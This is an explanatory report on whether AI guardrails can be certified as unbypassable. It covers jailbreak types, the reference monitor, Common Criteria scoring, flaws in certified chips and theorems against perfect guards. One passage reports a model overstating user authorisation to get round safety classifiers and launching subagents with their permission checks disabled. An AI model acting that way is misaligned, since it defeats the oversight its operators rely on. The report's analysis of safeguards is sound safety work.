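# Whether AI safeguards can be certified as unbypassable

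## Safeguards, bypasses and the two meanings of "unbypassable"

In June 2026, Trump administration officials said that the US AI developer Anthropic could bring back its model Claude Fable 5 only if it made sure that nobody could circumvent the model's guardrails. The WIRED article *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* (Lowell, 2026) reported this demand and security experts' view that no developer could meet it.

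A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure meant to stop an AI system from giving forbidden help or taking forbidden actions. Developers need safeguards because the same ability often serves opposite purposes. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help someone repair them or break in. A bypass, or "jailbreak", is an input or a course of action that produces the forbidden behaviour despite the safeguards. Whether anyone could certify that a system has no bypass depends on what "certify" means and on what counts as getting past a check. Computer security has used both ideas for more than fifty years, each with more than one meaning.

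### The layers around a model

Most people who use a leading AI model don't have a copy of it. They send text to the developer's servers, where several separate safeguards act before, during and after the reply. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. OpenAI describes a similar set for GPT-6 Astra: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers and later detection of abuse.

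In safety training, also called refusal training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its behaviour, until the model tends to decline dangerous requests. Unusual wording can sometimes get round this tendency.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read an exchange as it happens and block it when the request or the reply looks dangerous. They learn from examples. For Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic wrote rules about permitted and blocked content, developed training data from those rules and trained the classifier on the data. So even where a written rule exists, the classifier applies a statistical approximation of it.

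Access controls determine who may use which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The company may therefore allow some customers to get answers that it withholds from others.

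The last safeguard is offline monitoring, in which the developer searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Offline monitoring cannot retract a harmful answer, but it can shorten the time a bypass stays useful.

Developers call the combination of safeguards "defence in depth". If two layers each miss one attack in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated, together they should miss one in ten thousand. But a disguise that gets an attack past one AI reader may well get it past another, and then the second layer adds much less protection than it would if the misses were unrelated.

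All of these layers except safety training run on the developer's machines. Some developers publish their models' weights for download, and anyone who has the weights can run the model with no classifier, account check or log, or retrain it until the refusals disappear. A certificate for the original model would not apply to the altered copy. The question of unbypassable safeguards therefore mainly concerns hosted models, which run only on machines the developer controls, and it assumes that nobody steals the weights.

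### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the differences using a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests in this margin and usually nothing more. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them with one technique.

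The breadth of a jailbreak matters because serious harm usually takes several steps. Someone whose jailbreak works for only one step must find another bypass for the next, while a universal jailbreak may work for all of them. Breadth is one of four factors in Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, along with the capability gained, the effort needed to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it.

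When the government acted against Fable 5, Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower ones, and that someone would probably find universal ones eventually. It said it aimed to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive. Anthropic benefits from this distinction, since a finding it classifies as minor does it less harm. But the distinction is real, because a single narrow jailbreak refutes the claim that no jailbreak exists without refuting the claim that no universal jailbreak is known.

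### Testing, proof, certificate, warranty

People vouch for a safeguard in at least four ways, which public argument tends to run together.

| Kind of claim | Who makes it | What it states | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Whoever ran the test | These attempts got through, or failed to | The tester must correct the record; a bypass found later does not make an honest report false |
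| Formal verification | An engineer or mathematician, usually with a proof-checking program | The system meets a precise specification, under stated assumptions | The proof, the checker or an assumption contains an error |
| Certification | An independent body | The product met a written standard when the body examined it | The body may withdraw the certificate |
| Warranty | The seller or developer | Something is so | The promisor is answerable to whoever received the promise |

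The limits of testing have been known since at least Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force by a panel of specialists. The panel considered "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a system on its owner's behalf. A successful break-in reveals flaws, but the panel held that after a failed attempt one can say only that the system's security is unknown. The panel was right that failure doesn't settle whether a way in exists. But thousands of hours of failed attempts by capable people do show that people like them can't easily break in.

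The same report already used "certify" in two senses, explaining it in one place as "be convinced" and in another as "guarantee". Three years later, Saltzer (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined it as checking a protection mechanism for accuracy, correctness and completeness. An examiner can check a mechanism and be convinced by it without guaranteeing it. An official who asks for certified guardrails may therefore want a guarantee but receive the examiner's opinion.

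### The reference monitor

In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach data above their clearance. Locks and guards can't stop someone who is allowed to use the computer, so the computer itself had to control what each program could access.

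The panel built its answer on the reference monitor, a mechanism that allows or refuses each action a program attempts by looking it up in a table. The table has a row for every user or program, a column for every file, device or program they might want to use, and the permitted actions (read, write, execute) in each cell. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) sets three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamperproof, since an attacker who can alter it can make it allow anything. It must always be invoked, for every program including the operating system. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which the study equates with being capable of proof.

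The HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the time, failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a rudimentary reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as part of the checking mechanism, then the mechanism ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, the panel noted that people had already broken in.

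To certify such a system, the panel wanted a proof that the design was secure and a demonstration that the finished machine matched it. The panel also noted that the reference monitor depends on correct identification of users, protection of the building and communication lines, and working hardware, none of which the concept covers.

The Common Criteria, an international standard under which governments certify the security of products, still uses this idea. Its *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards and similar devices* (2014) defines non-bypassability as the property that the security function is always invoked and that nobody can circumvent it. This first requires that the design contain no unexpected or undocumented path around the function. The document also counts leaks as bypasses, since a chip can reveal a secret key through its power consumption even when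 every check on it works as designed.

### A check that sees everything and still gets one wrong

In this tradition, to bypass a check is to find a way around it. Suppose a company sends all outgoing e-mail through a filter meant to stop any message that discloses a planned merger, and there is no other route out of the building. An employee writes to a cousin: "Lunch with the Leeds people went very well. I'd hang on to those shares." The filter detects no mention of a merger and sends the message. The employee has leaked the secret, yet the filter is still non-bypassable in the 1972 sense because the message did not go around it.

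"Unbypassable" thus has two senses. It can mean that the check is *always invoked*, so no request or action can avoid it, or that the check is *never wrong*, in that it never passes what it should stop. The demand over Fable 5 requires the second sense, because a jailbreak in the usual sense is a request that the classifiers examine and approve.

Anderson's panel also required the mechanism to work correctly in every case. That was a modest requirement, because someone with authority had filled in the table beforehand and the mechanism only had to look up the answer. Nobody can draw up such a table for every sentence a person might type. Many of the cybersecurity requests that worry Anthropic, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, are also the daily work of people whom companies hire to test their defences. The company says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation.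 The text of a request need not contain either fact, so a classifier could interpret every word correctly and still misclassify the request.

Real systems fail in both senses. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic reported rare cases from internal use in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A check that accepts such an overstatement has run but reached the wrong result. In very rare cases the model also launched subagents (AI agents working under it) with their permission checks disabled, so those checks never ran. Anthropic reported that these events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

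### What a claim has to name

It is easy to never be wrong in this sense if nothing else matters, because a filter that blocks every message never lets a bad one through. The wide safety margin on Fable 5 moved in that direction, and as a result its classifiers produced false positives, meaning they blocked harmless requests. Anyone making a claim about a safeguard therefore has to state the *tolerated error* on both sides, meaning how many dangerous requests it may let through and how many harmless ones it may block.

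It also has to name the *forbidden behaviour*, which can change over time. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, but lets it find the rest. The line shifts whenever a competitor releases a better model. The company gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that had led a model to the flaw at that time, when by assumption no other tool could find it, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

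This is one reason a claim needs a *period*. Another is that developers retrain their classifiers and attackers learn, so a result from July may describe a system that no longer exists in October.

Finally, there is the *attacker*. Anderson put the definition of the threats before any design, and the second volume also calls for the intended use and the surroundings. Common Criteria evaluators likewise ask whether an attacker with a stated "attack potential", a score based on factors such as time, skill and equipment, could exploit a weakness.

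A claim with all four parts might be that, from July to September, a person with an ordinary account and a hundred hours has at most a one in a thousand chance of getting working ransomware from the model, while the safeguards block no more than one in fifty harmless programming requests. These figures are invented, but evidence could count for or against such a claim. "Nobody can circumvent the guardrails" covers any forbidden behaviour and any attacker, has no end date, allows no misses, and leaves unspecified how many harmless requests may be blocked. On 12 June, Anthropic said it suspected that perfect resistance was "not currently possible" for any developer, and by 30 June it was making the stronger statement that full robustness was "probably impossible" for any AI model.

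## What a security certificate attests

Like developers of AI safeguards, makers of smart cards, passport chips and payment terminals cannot show that nobody will ever break their products. For decades, banks and governments have still wanted an independent statement about security before they buy. Many such statements rest on the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) and its handbook for evaluators (ISO/IEC 18045). An examiner working under these standards certifies only that a particular product met a written list of claims, and that the examiner found no attack that would let an attacker of a stated strength defeat them.

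### From claim to certificate

If the maker of the e-mail filter in the earlier example, which a company uses to stop messages that disclose a planned merger, wants a certificate, it first has to define the *target of evaluation*, the exact thing that the evaluators will examine. This may be a whole product or part of one. For the EUCC, the European Union's version of the scheme, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires the certifier to specify which it was.

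Next the maker writes a *security target*, a document that describes the threats the product protects against, how it does so, and the surroundings in which it operates. For the filter, the threat is an employee who e-mails merger details to an outsider. The maker might assume that the building has no other internet connection and that the administrators are honest. It might then claim that every outgoing message passes through the filter, and that the filter holds back any message containing a term on the administrators' list. A maker can write the security target from scratch or build on a *protection profile*, a ready-made set of requirements for a category of products such as passports.

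Evaluators at a laboratory then read the design documents, repeat some of the maker's tests, run tests of their own and try to break in. They report to a certification body, which is independent of the testing and checks that the laboratory applied the method correctly and that the evidence supports its conclusions. If the certification body has no objection, it issues the certificate and publishes a report.

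The EUCC requires makers to have their products assessed by an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (European Parliament and Council, 2019), known as the Cybersecurity Act, lets them choose one anywhere in the Union, which gives each body a commercial reason not to be the strictest in Europe. As a check on this, at least once every five years other certifiers must inspect the work of any body that issues the higher grade of certificate.

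Suppose that, after certification, the filter lets through the employee's hint about the Leeds lunch, which contains no listed term. Every statement in the security target is still true, and so is the certificate. The laboratory confirmed that the filter was always invoked and that it compared messages with a list. Its evaluation did not cover whether a list of words can catch every way of disclosing a merger.

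A careful buyer could have found this out from the certificate's public report, though not from the word "certified" alone. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the EUCC, requires the report to state the assumptions behind the certificate and any threats a user might care about that the product does not counter.

### What the seven levels grade

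Common Criteria (2022) defines seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, each a package of tasks for the maker and the evaluators.

| Level | Official name | Main additions at this level | Attacker the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests; a search for publicly known flaws | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design description; evidence of the maker's own tests | Basic |
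| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A complete description of the interfaces; the source code or its equivalent | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted, precise notation; a clearer structure | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies; a simple, layered design | High |
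| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal specification and high-level design; a repeat of all the maker's tests | High |

At each successive level in the table, the evaluators examine the maker's claims more closely. Those claims come from the security target, and a higher level does not make them broader. The word filter could therefore reach EAL5 while a rival product that tried to judge the meaning of each message reached only EAL2, and the rival might still stop more leaks. EAL7 requires more evidence from the maker and a more thorough review of it than EAL6, but it does not assume a stronger attacker. The same is true of EAL3 compared with EAL2.

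Certificates often carry a plus sign, as in EAL5+, which means the maker took on extra tasks, or stricter versions of the usual ones, from elsewhere in the standard.

At the top levels, a "formal" description is written in a language with fixed grammar, meanings and rules of inference, so that people can derive one statement from another as in mathematics. For EAL7, the maker supplies a formal model of selected security policies, a formal specification of what the product does and a formal presentation of its high-level design, and shows that they correspond. The detailed design need only be semi-formal. Evaluators check the program itself by analysis and testing, although some software projects outside the scheme have proved their programs correct.

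Common Criteria describes EAL7 as practical only for products whose security functions are tightly focused and suited to extensive formal analysis. This is the old requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. The word filter might qualify, but a filter that had to recognise every disclosure of a merger would first need a formal definition of such a disclosure, which nobody has.

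These levels are current. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the second edition of the volume that contains them, came out in April 2026 and mainly updates terminology and corrects mistakes.

### Scoring an attacker

The last column of the table depends on the evaluation's vulnerability analysis, which the standard labels AVA_VAN and divides into five increasingly strict components. For AVA_VAN.1, evaluators look up publicly known flaws and test for them. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, they also study the design for unreported flaws, and by AVA_VAN.5 they follow a systematic plan that covers all the design evidence.

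A product does not automatically fail evaluation when an attack succeeds. The evaluators first work out the attack potential by adding up points from a table in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and mount the attack | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two months 7; up to three months 10; up to four months 13; up to five months 15; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
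| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A maker shares restricted knowledge with other firms under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals hold critical knowledge. The total determines which components the product can still pass.

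| Total for a successful attack | Attack potential | Components the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

Suppose one expert finds a bypass in a month, using public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer. The month counts for 4 points, the expertise for 6, and the other factors add nothing. The total of 10 rates the attack as Enhanced-Basic. The product can still pass AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, which allows certification at EAL1 to EAL3. It fails AVA_VAN.3, so it cannot be certified at EAL4 or higher.

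Changing only the time the expert needed can change the verdict. With two weeks, the total would be 8 and the product would fail every component. With three months, the total would be 16 and the product could pass AVA_VAN.3. With seven months, the total would be 19 plus 6, or 25, and the product could pass the most demanding component, although everyone involved would know that a lone expert with a laptop can break it. The standard's term for a weakness that evaluators know about and tolerate in this way is a *residual* vulnerability.

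Attacks on hosted AI models tend to score low on this table. They rarely need special equipment or inside knowledge, and access costs only the price of an account, so nearly all the points have to come from time and expertise. However, the developer can make access harder. The table rates access as difficult when an attack uses up at least a hundred samples of the product, which for a chip means a hundred ruined chips. If the developer closed suspicious accounts so quickly that the expert above went through a hundred of them, and an evaluator counted accounts as samples, the total would rise from 10 to 20 and the model could pass AVA_VAN.4, even though its classifiers were no better than before.

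The standard's worked example, a terminal that asks for a pass number, shows why the number of attempts matters. In the weakest case the standard considers, the user picks four different digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. The terminal doesn't allow the 14 that run in sequence, like 3456 or 6543, which leaves 5,026. It locks for an hour after a sixth wrong entry but resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker who waits for the resets can make 60 attempts an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 attempts, or about 42 hours. A layman could manage that within a week, for a total of 1 point. The terminal is therefore far too weak to pass, even though it rejects every wrong number and accepts the right one.

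Common Criteria states that the point values "are not mathematically proven", and that several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may combine into an easier attack. A more serious problem for AI safeguards is that a single total combines the effort of finding an attack with the effort of using it. After an expert publishes a method, the next attacker may be able to use it in an afternoon without any expertise.

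Evaluators of smart cards deal with this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition on another card. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, compared their method with the general one. Spending more than four months on discovery earns at most 6 points, while spending that long on repetition earns up to 10. A text jailbreak would earn almost nothing for repetition, because anyone can copy it. This is presumably why Anthropic's draft severity scale includes how easily others could obtain a technique.

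### Fifteen minutes with hand tools

Makers sell safes rated by how many minutes they resist attack. UL, an American testing company, gives the rating TL-15 to a safe if its testers fail to get through the door in 15 minutes of working time with hand tools, drills and similar equipment. TL-30 doubles the time and adds cutting wheels and power saws. The much tougher TXTL-60 allows an hour and adds cutting torches and explosives. Buyers treat a TL-15 rating as the time available for a guard or the police to arrive, not as a promise that the safe is impossible to open, and choose an alarm accordingly.

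An AVA_VAN result is like a safe's burglary rating, but it measures resistance in points instead of minutes. It is less dependable, even when the testing is good, because a flaw in a widely used program may expose every copy at once, whereas a burglar who has opened one safe must spend the full time again on the next and risk arrest each time. Burglars' tools also improve more slowly than the tools used to attack software. The evaluators' handbook warns that new technology can reduce the attack potential needed to exploit a known weakness. Software that did part of an expert's work would reduce the points for both time and expertise.

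### "Substantial" and "high"

An EUCC certificate at the level "substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and one at the level "high" covers AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. A product that the expert bypasses in a month could therefore still be certified as "substantial", but not as "high".

According to the Cybersecurity Act, evaluation for the "high" level should at least test resistance to elaborate attacks by people with "significant skills and resources". Under the points system for rating attacks, a product can be certified as "high" with weaker resistance than that. If a lone expert with an ordinary computer needs three months to break a product, the attack scores 16 points, and the product can pass AVA_VAN.3 and receive a "high" certificate. The official label also shows the AVA_VAN number, which is more informative than the word "high".

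An AI developer would have trouble getting the top components, AVA_VAN.4 and 5. Under the European Commission's rules, certifiers can normally award them only where there is an agreed, detailed evaluation method for that kind of product. The two families of products with such a method are smart cards and similar chips, and devices with a protective casing, such as payment terminals. A few other products qualify through an approved protection profile, and anything else needs an exception from a national authority. Another obstacle is that the scheme is for products, while a hosted AI model looks more like what the Act calls a service.

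The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe a certificate as confirmation that someone carried out the evaluation properly. Certification attests that products, services and processes have undergone testing and comply with certain requirements laid down elsewhere, but it "cannot guarantee per se" that they "are cyber secure". Under another recital, information for the public should stress that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee complete security, and a third states that "no ICT product or ICT service is wholly cyber-secure". An EU certificate of any grade therefore does not guarantee that nobody can get past a product's defences. In *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the European Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the Act.

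### Certified products that failed

Some products with high-level certificates have turned out to have serious flaws. In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips generated secret keys. Some affected devices were certified at EAL5+, and the flaw had been present since at least 2012. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or more times higher. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 750,000 national identity cards.

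TPM-Fail followed in November 2019. Trusted platform modules, or TPMs, protect a computer's secret keys, and a team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, the University of Lübeck and the University of California San Diego found that two kinds leaked them. One was Intel firmware and the other was an STMicroelectronics chip certified at EAL4+. In one demonstration, the team recovered a server's key over a network in about five hours.

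EUCLEAK, the most serious case for the certification process, concerns secure elements, the small chips that store secret keys and do cryptographic work inside bank cards, passports and login devices. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) notes that these chips undergo the highest level of security evaluation and that people often consider them inviolable. He found a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library that let an attacker extract a secret key. His company, NinjaLab, reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

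According to an account quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024), the evaluations ran from 2010 to 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for everything else, and certifiers also carried out almost 30 reviews to keep existing certificates in force. Roche's *EUCLEAK* slides state that the card on which he worked out the flaw had received EAL5+ in 2018. The best-known affected product was the YubiKey 5, a small device that many companies use to secure employees' logins. Roche began reporting the flaw in April 2024, and by late July Infineon had told him that it had a tested fix, according to SC Media.

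Three famous failures are too few to establish a failure rate. *sec-certs* (2023) took a more systematic approach, using software to collect all Common Criteria certificates and their accompanying documents and match the certified products with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of known flaws. The researchers wrote the software because critical flaws kept appearing in products with high assurance levels, which they thought called the purpose of certification into question, and because nobody had an overview of the security of certified products.

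A flaw in a certified product does not refute the certificate if it lies in a part that the security target does not cover. A lack of recorded flaws may only mean that no outsider has looked for them, which is likely for products that researchers cannot easily buy.

### Whether the certificates were wrong

Defenders of certification can reply that the certificates attested to less than the public supposed. Even AVA_VAN.5 does not rule out attacks rated Beyond High, and EUCLEAK may have been one. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), describes an attack that needs physical access and expensive equipment. If an expert also needed more than six months to develop it, the attack scores 25 points on the general table even without counting the equipment, and the certificate remains true. Smart-card evaluators use separate scores and might reach a different total.

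Identity cards provide some support for the reply. Some of them contain chips from the affected Infineon series, but heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that the cards were not vulnerable. A flaw in a chip's library therefore does not make the certificate of every product built on the chip false.

That may make the certificates accurate as worded, but it does little to justify the evaluations behind them. A residual vulnerability is a weakness that evaluators have found and judged too hard to exploit. The laboratories that examined Infineon's library missed the EUCLEAK flaw, so they made no such judgement about it. Looking for such flaws was part of their task, since the Common Criteria rules for smart cards count leaks of secret information as bypasses. If the certificates stayed true, that was partly luck, and an evaluation that misses an expensive attack can also miss a cheap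 one.

ROCA was much cheaper. The attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the device, and the researchers estimated that breaking the shorter keys would cost under $100 in rented computing. For certificates that covered key generation, it is hard to think of a narrower claim that would still have been true.

In many of the 80 evaluations, the evaluators had probably taken the library on trust, because certification schemes encourage laboratories to reuse earlier results. When a maker builds a card on a certified chip, the card's evaluators rely on the chip's evaluation, and someone who renews a certificate starts from the previous file. If 80 independent teams had missed the flaw, that would suggest it was extraordinarily hard to find, but these repeated evaluations added little evidence. A second AI classifier adds little for the same reason when it shares the first one's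 blind spots.

The process still has value. An attacker who must take a device to a laboratory is much less dangerous than one who can work from home, and years of evaluation had plausibly already removed the easier physical attacks on these chips. The record supports confidence that a certified chip is hard to attack in the ways evaluators know about, but it gives much less reason to think that no other way exists.

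### A certificate belongs to one version

Under the EUCC, products that a maker sells with reference to a certificate must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. The certificate normally lasts at most five years. It can end early even if the product has not changed, because attackers have improved. If a reassessment goes badly, the certifier withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

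A maker who alters a certified product and wants to keep the certificate must send the certifier an analysis of every change and its effects. In its amendment of December 2025, the European Commission defined a minor change as one that does not adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate. For a minor change, the certifier adds a maintenance report and the certificate remains valid. A major change may adversely affect that assurance, so it requires a new evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. The Commission includes changing a product to fix an exploitable vulnerability among its examples of major changes.

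A maker who repairs a flaw therefore has a product that no laboratory has examined, while the flawed version still matches its certificate. The EUCC reduces this problem by requiring a maker who learns of a possible vulnerability to analyse it and report it if it proves exploitable. The certifier can suspend the certificate in the meantime. The laboratory can also examine the maker's patching procedure in advance. The maker may then release a repair for a critical vulnerability immediately, while re-evaluation is under way, provided that it submits the repair to the laboratory within five working days.

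These rules suit smart cards because, as GlobalPlatform points out, makers often cannot update the cards once they are in use. The card in someone's wallet is still the one the laboratory examined, including any flaw it had. The rules suit AI safeguards badly. If a developer revised its model or classifiers every month, it would produce 60 versions over the life of a five-year certificate, and the laboratory would have examined only one of them.

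Most of those revisions would be hard to classify as minor. A maker of ordinary software can often point to the few parts of a program it changed and argue that the rest behaves as before. But retraining can alter numbers throughout a classifier, and only new testing can show which requests it will now treat differently. Retraining a classifier to stop a newly discovered jailbreak also closely resembles the Commission's own example of a major change, so the faster a developer repaired jailbreaks, the more time it would spend under re-evaluation.

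A developer could avoid this by limiting the target of evaluation to parts that rarely change, such as the code that sends every request through the classifier, the account checks and the logs. The EUCC already allows a maker with an approved patching procedure to change functions outside the target without affecting the certificate. The developer could then replace the classifier at any time, and the certificate would still attest that the classifier was always invoked, but not how often it was wrong.

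## Theorems on why no general guardrail can be perfect

Certifying that a classifier never makes a mistake is harder than certifying that it always runs. For some rules it is impossible, because no program can apply them correctly in every case. Since 2023, researchers have published several proofs of such limits on AI safeguards. Each depends on assumptions that real systems only partly meet, and none shows that a particular hosted model, such as Claude Fable 5, has a bypass.

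### Sound, permissive and exact guards

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give the most general of these proofs. They start from a *generator*, a program that takes a prompt and a series of random choices and always produces an output. A language model roughly fits this description because it picks its words partly at random. A *policy* is a set of forbidden outputs, and all others are permitted. A *guard* is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always either blocks the output or passes it. It can be a simple word list or another language model.

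A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. Soundness or permissiveness alone is easy to achieve, by blocking everything or by passing everything. For jailbreaks, a sound guard is "never wrong", since nothing forbidden gets past it. It can still have false positives, which an exact guard does not.

The proof assumes a fully defined policy. For the e-mail filter in the earlier example, that policy would be the complete set of messages that disclose the merger, and nobody has defined that set.

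### Turning a guard into an algorithm

Amer and colleagues assume that the generator is *full*, meaning that it can output any finite string of characters. They prove that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given string is forbidden.

Half of this is obvious, because anyone who has such an algorithm can use it as the guard. For the other half, suppose that someone has built an exact guard. Anyone could then use it to test any string they like:

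1. List all combinations of a prompt and random choices in a fixed order.
2. Run the model on one combination after another until it outputs the string. This search always ends, because the model can output every string.
3. Give the guard the string, together with the prompt that produced it.
4. Read off the verdict. Since the guard is exact, it blocks the string if the policy forbids it and passes it otherwise.

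These four steps are an algorithm that decides the policy. If a policy has no such algorithm, it has no exact guard either, and better engineering or a more intelligent guard cannot change this.

A guard for an undecidable policy also makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, an engineer could add a list of corrections and obtain an exact guard, which cannot exist. A sound guard, whose mistakes are all false positives, must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive guard must pass infinitely many forbidden ones. Even a guard that decides partly at random will give the wrong verdict at least half the time on some output.

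### Rules that no guard can apply exactly

A ban on certain phrases is decidable, because a program can search any text for them. Some equally precise rules are undecidable. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no algorithm can sort all sentences of arithmetic into true and false ones. No guardrail can therefore exactly enforce a policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and allows every true one.

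Rules about what a program does when run are more relevant to AI safeguards, since models write a lot of code. For these rules, the proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever.

Suppose a policy forbids programs that ever delete the user's files. Any harmless program can be extended to delete the files once its original work finishes. The policy forbids the extended program exactly when the original program finishes. A guard that classified every extended program correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such guard exists. The same argument, a version of Rice's theorem from 1953, covers every policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform, unless the policy forbids all programs or none.

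For example, the harmless program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and finish if it finds one. To classify the second program, a guard would have to determine whether Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. A guard might happen to classify this program correctly, but it cannot do so for every program built this way.

Small changes to a rule can make it decidable. A policy that forbids deleting files within the first million steps has an exact guard, which runs each program in isolation for a million steps and checks whether it deletes any files. However, a program that deletes files after that point complies with the new rule. A developer could also let the model write only programs whose running time has a known limit.

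The mathematical results are much weaker for text that people read. Amer and colleagues prove that no exact guard exists for messages that lead a reader to do harm, but they assume an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that this "is not a theorem about persuasion". Their proof also does not establish that a rule against helping people to make weapons is undecidable. The more immediate problem is that nobody has defined such a rule precisely enough for the question to have an answer.

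If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible guard, whether it is sound by reading its code. This holds even for a policy as simple as banning one word. The proof uses guards that block everything until some unrelated program has finished, so an algorithm that certified them all correctly would again solve the halting problem. People can still prove that particular guards are sound.

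### Watching actions instead of reading programs

A *monitor* watches a program while it runs and can stop it before each action, whereas a guard judges the program before it runs. Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem for monitors. An exact monitor stops every forbidden sequence of actions and never interrupts a permitted one. Such a monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can determine, for every finite sequence of actions, whether it breaks the policy.

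This condition is often easy to meet. The rule against deleting files has no exact guard, but it has an exact monitor, which stops the program when it tries to delete a file. The monitor doesn't have to predict anything, but it needs a list of the harmful actions and must be able to observe every action and stop each one. These requirements are close to the conditions that Anderson's panel set for the reference monitor in 1972, and engineers have since proved that working systems meet some of them.

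The advantage disappears when the harm lies in a text. A monitor that must stop only e-mails that disclose the merger has to classify each message before it is sent, which is the same problem a guard has to solve. If the policy on messages is undecidable, no exact monitor exists.

### Limited length and average error

Commercial models have a maximum output length, so they are not full generators and the theorem about guards does not strictly apply to them. A length limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a table could in principle list the correct verdict for each. Amer and colleagues note this and conclude that an exact guard exists for every fixed limit. They also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can construct these guards for all limits.

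The table exists in principle, but nobody could store it or fill it in. There are 27¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁴³, possible texts of 100 characters using only the 26 letters and the space, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. A compact rule might do the same job for some policies, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find it. For real systems, then, the obstacle to a perfect guard is the effort and computation needed to find and run it, and the theorem sets no minimum for either.

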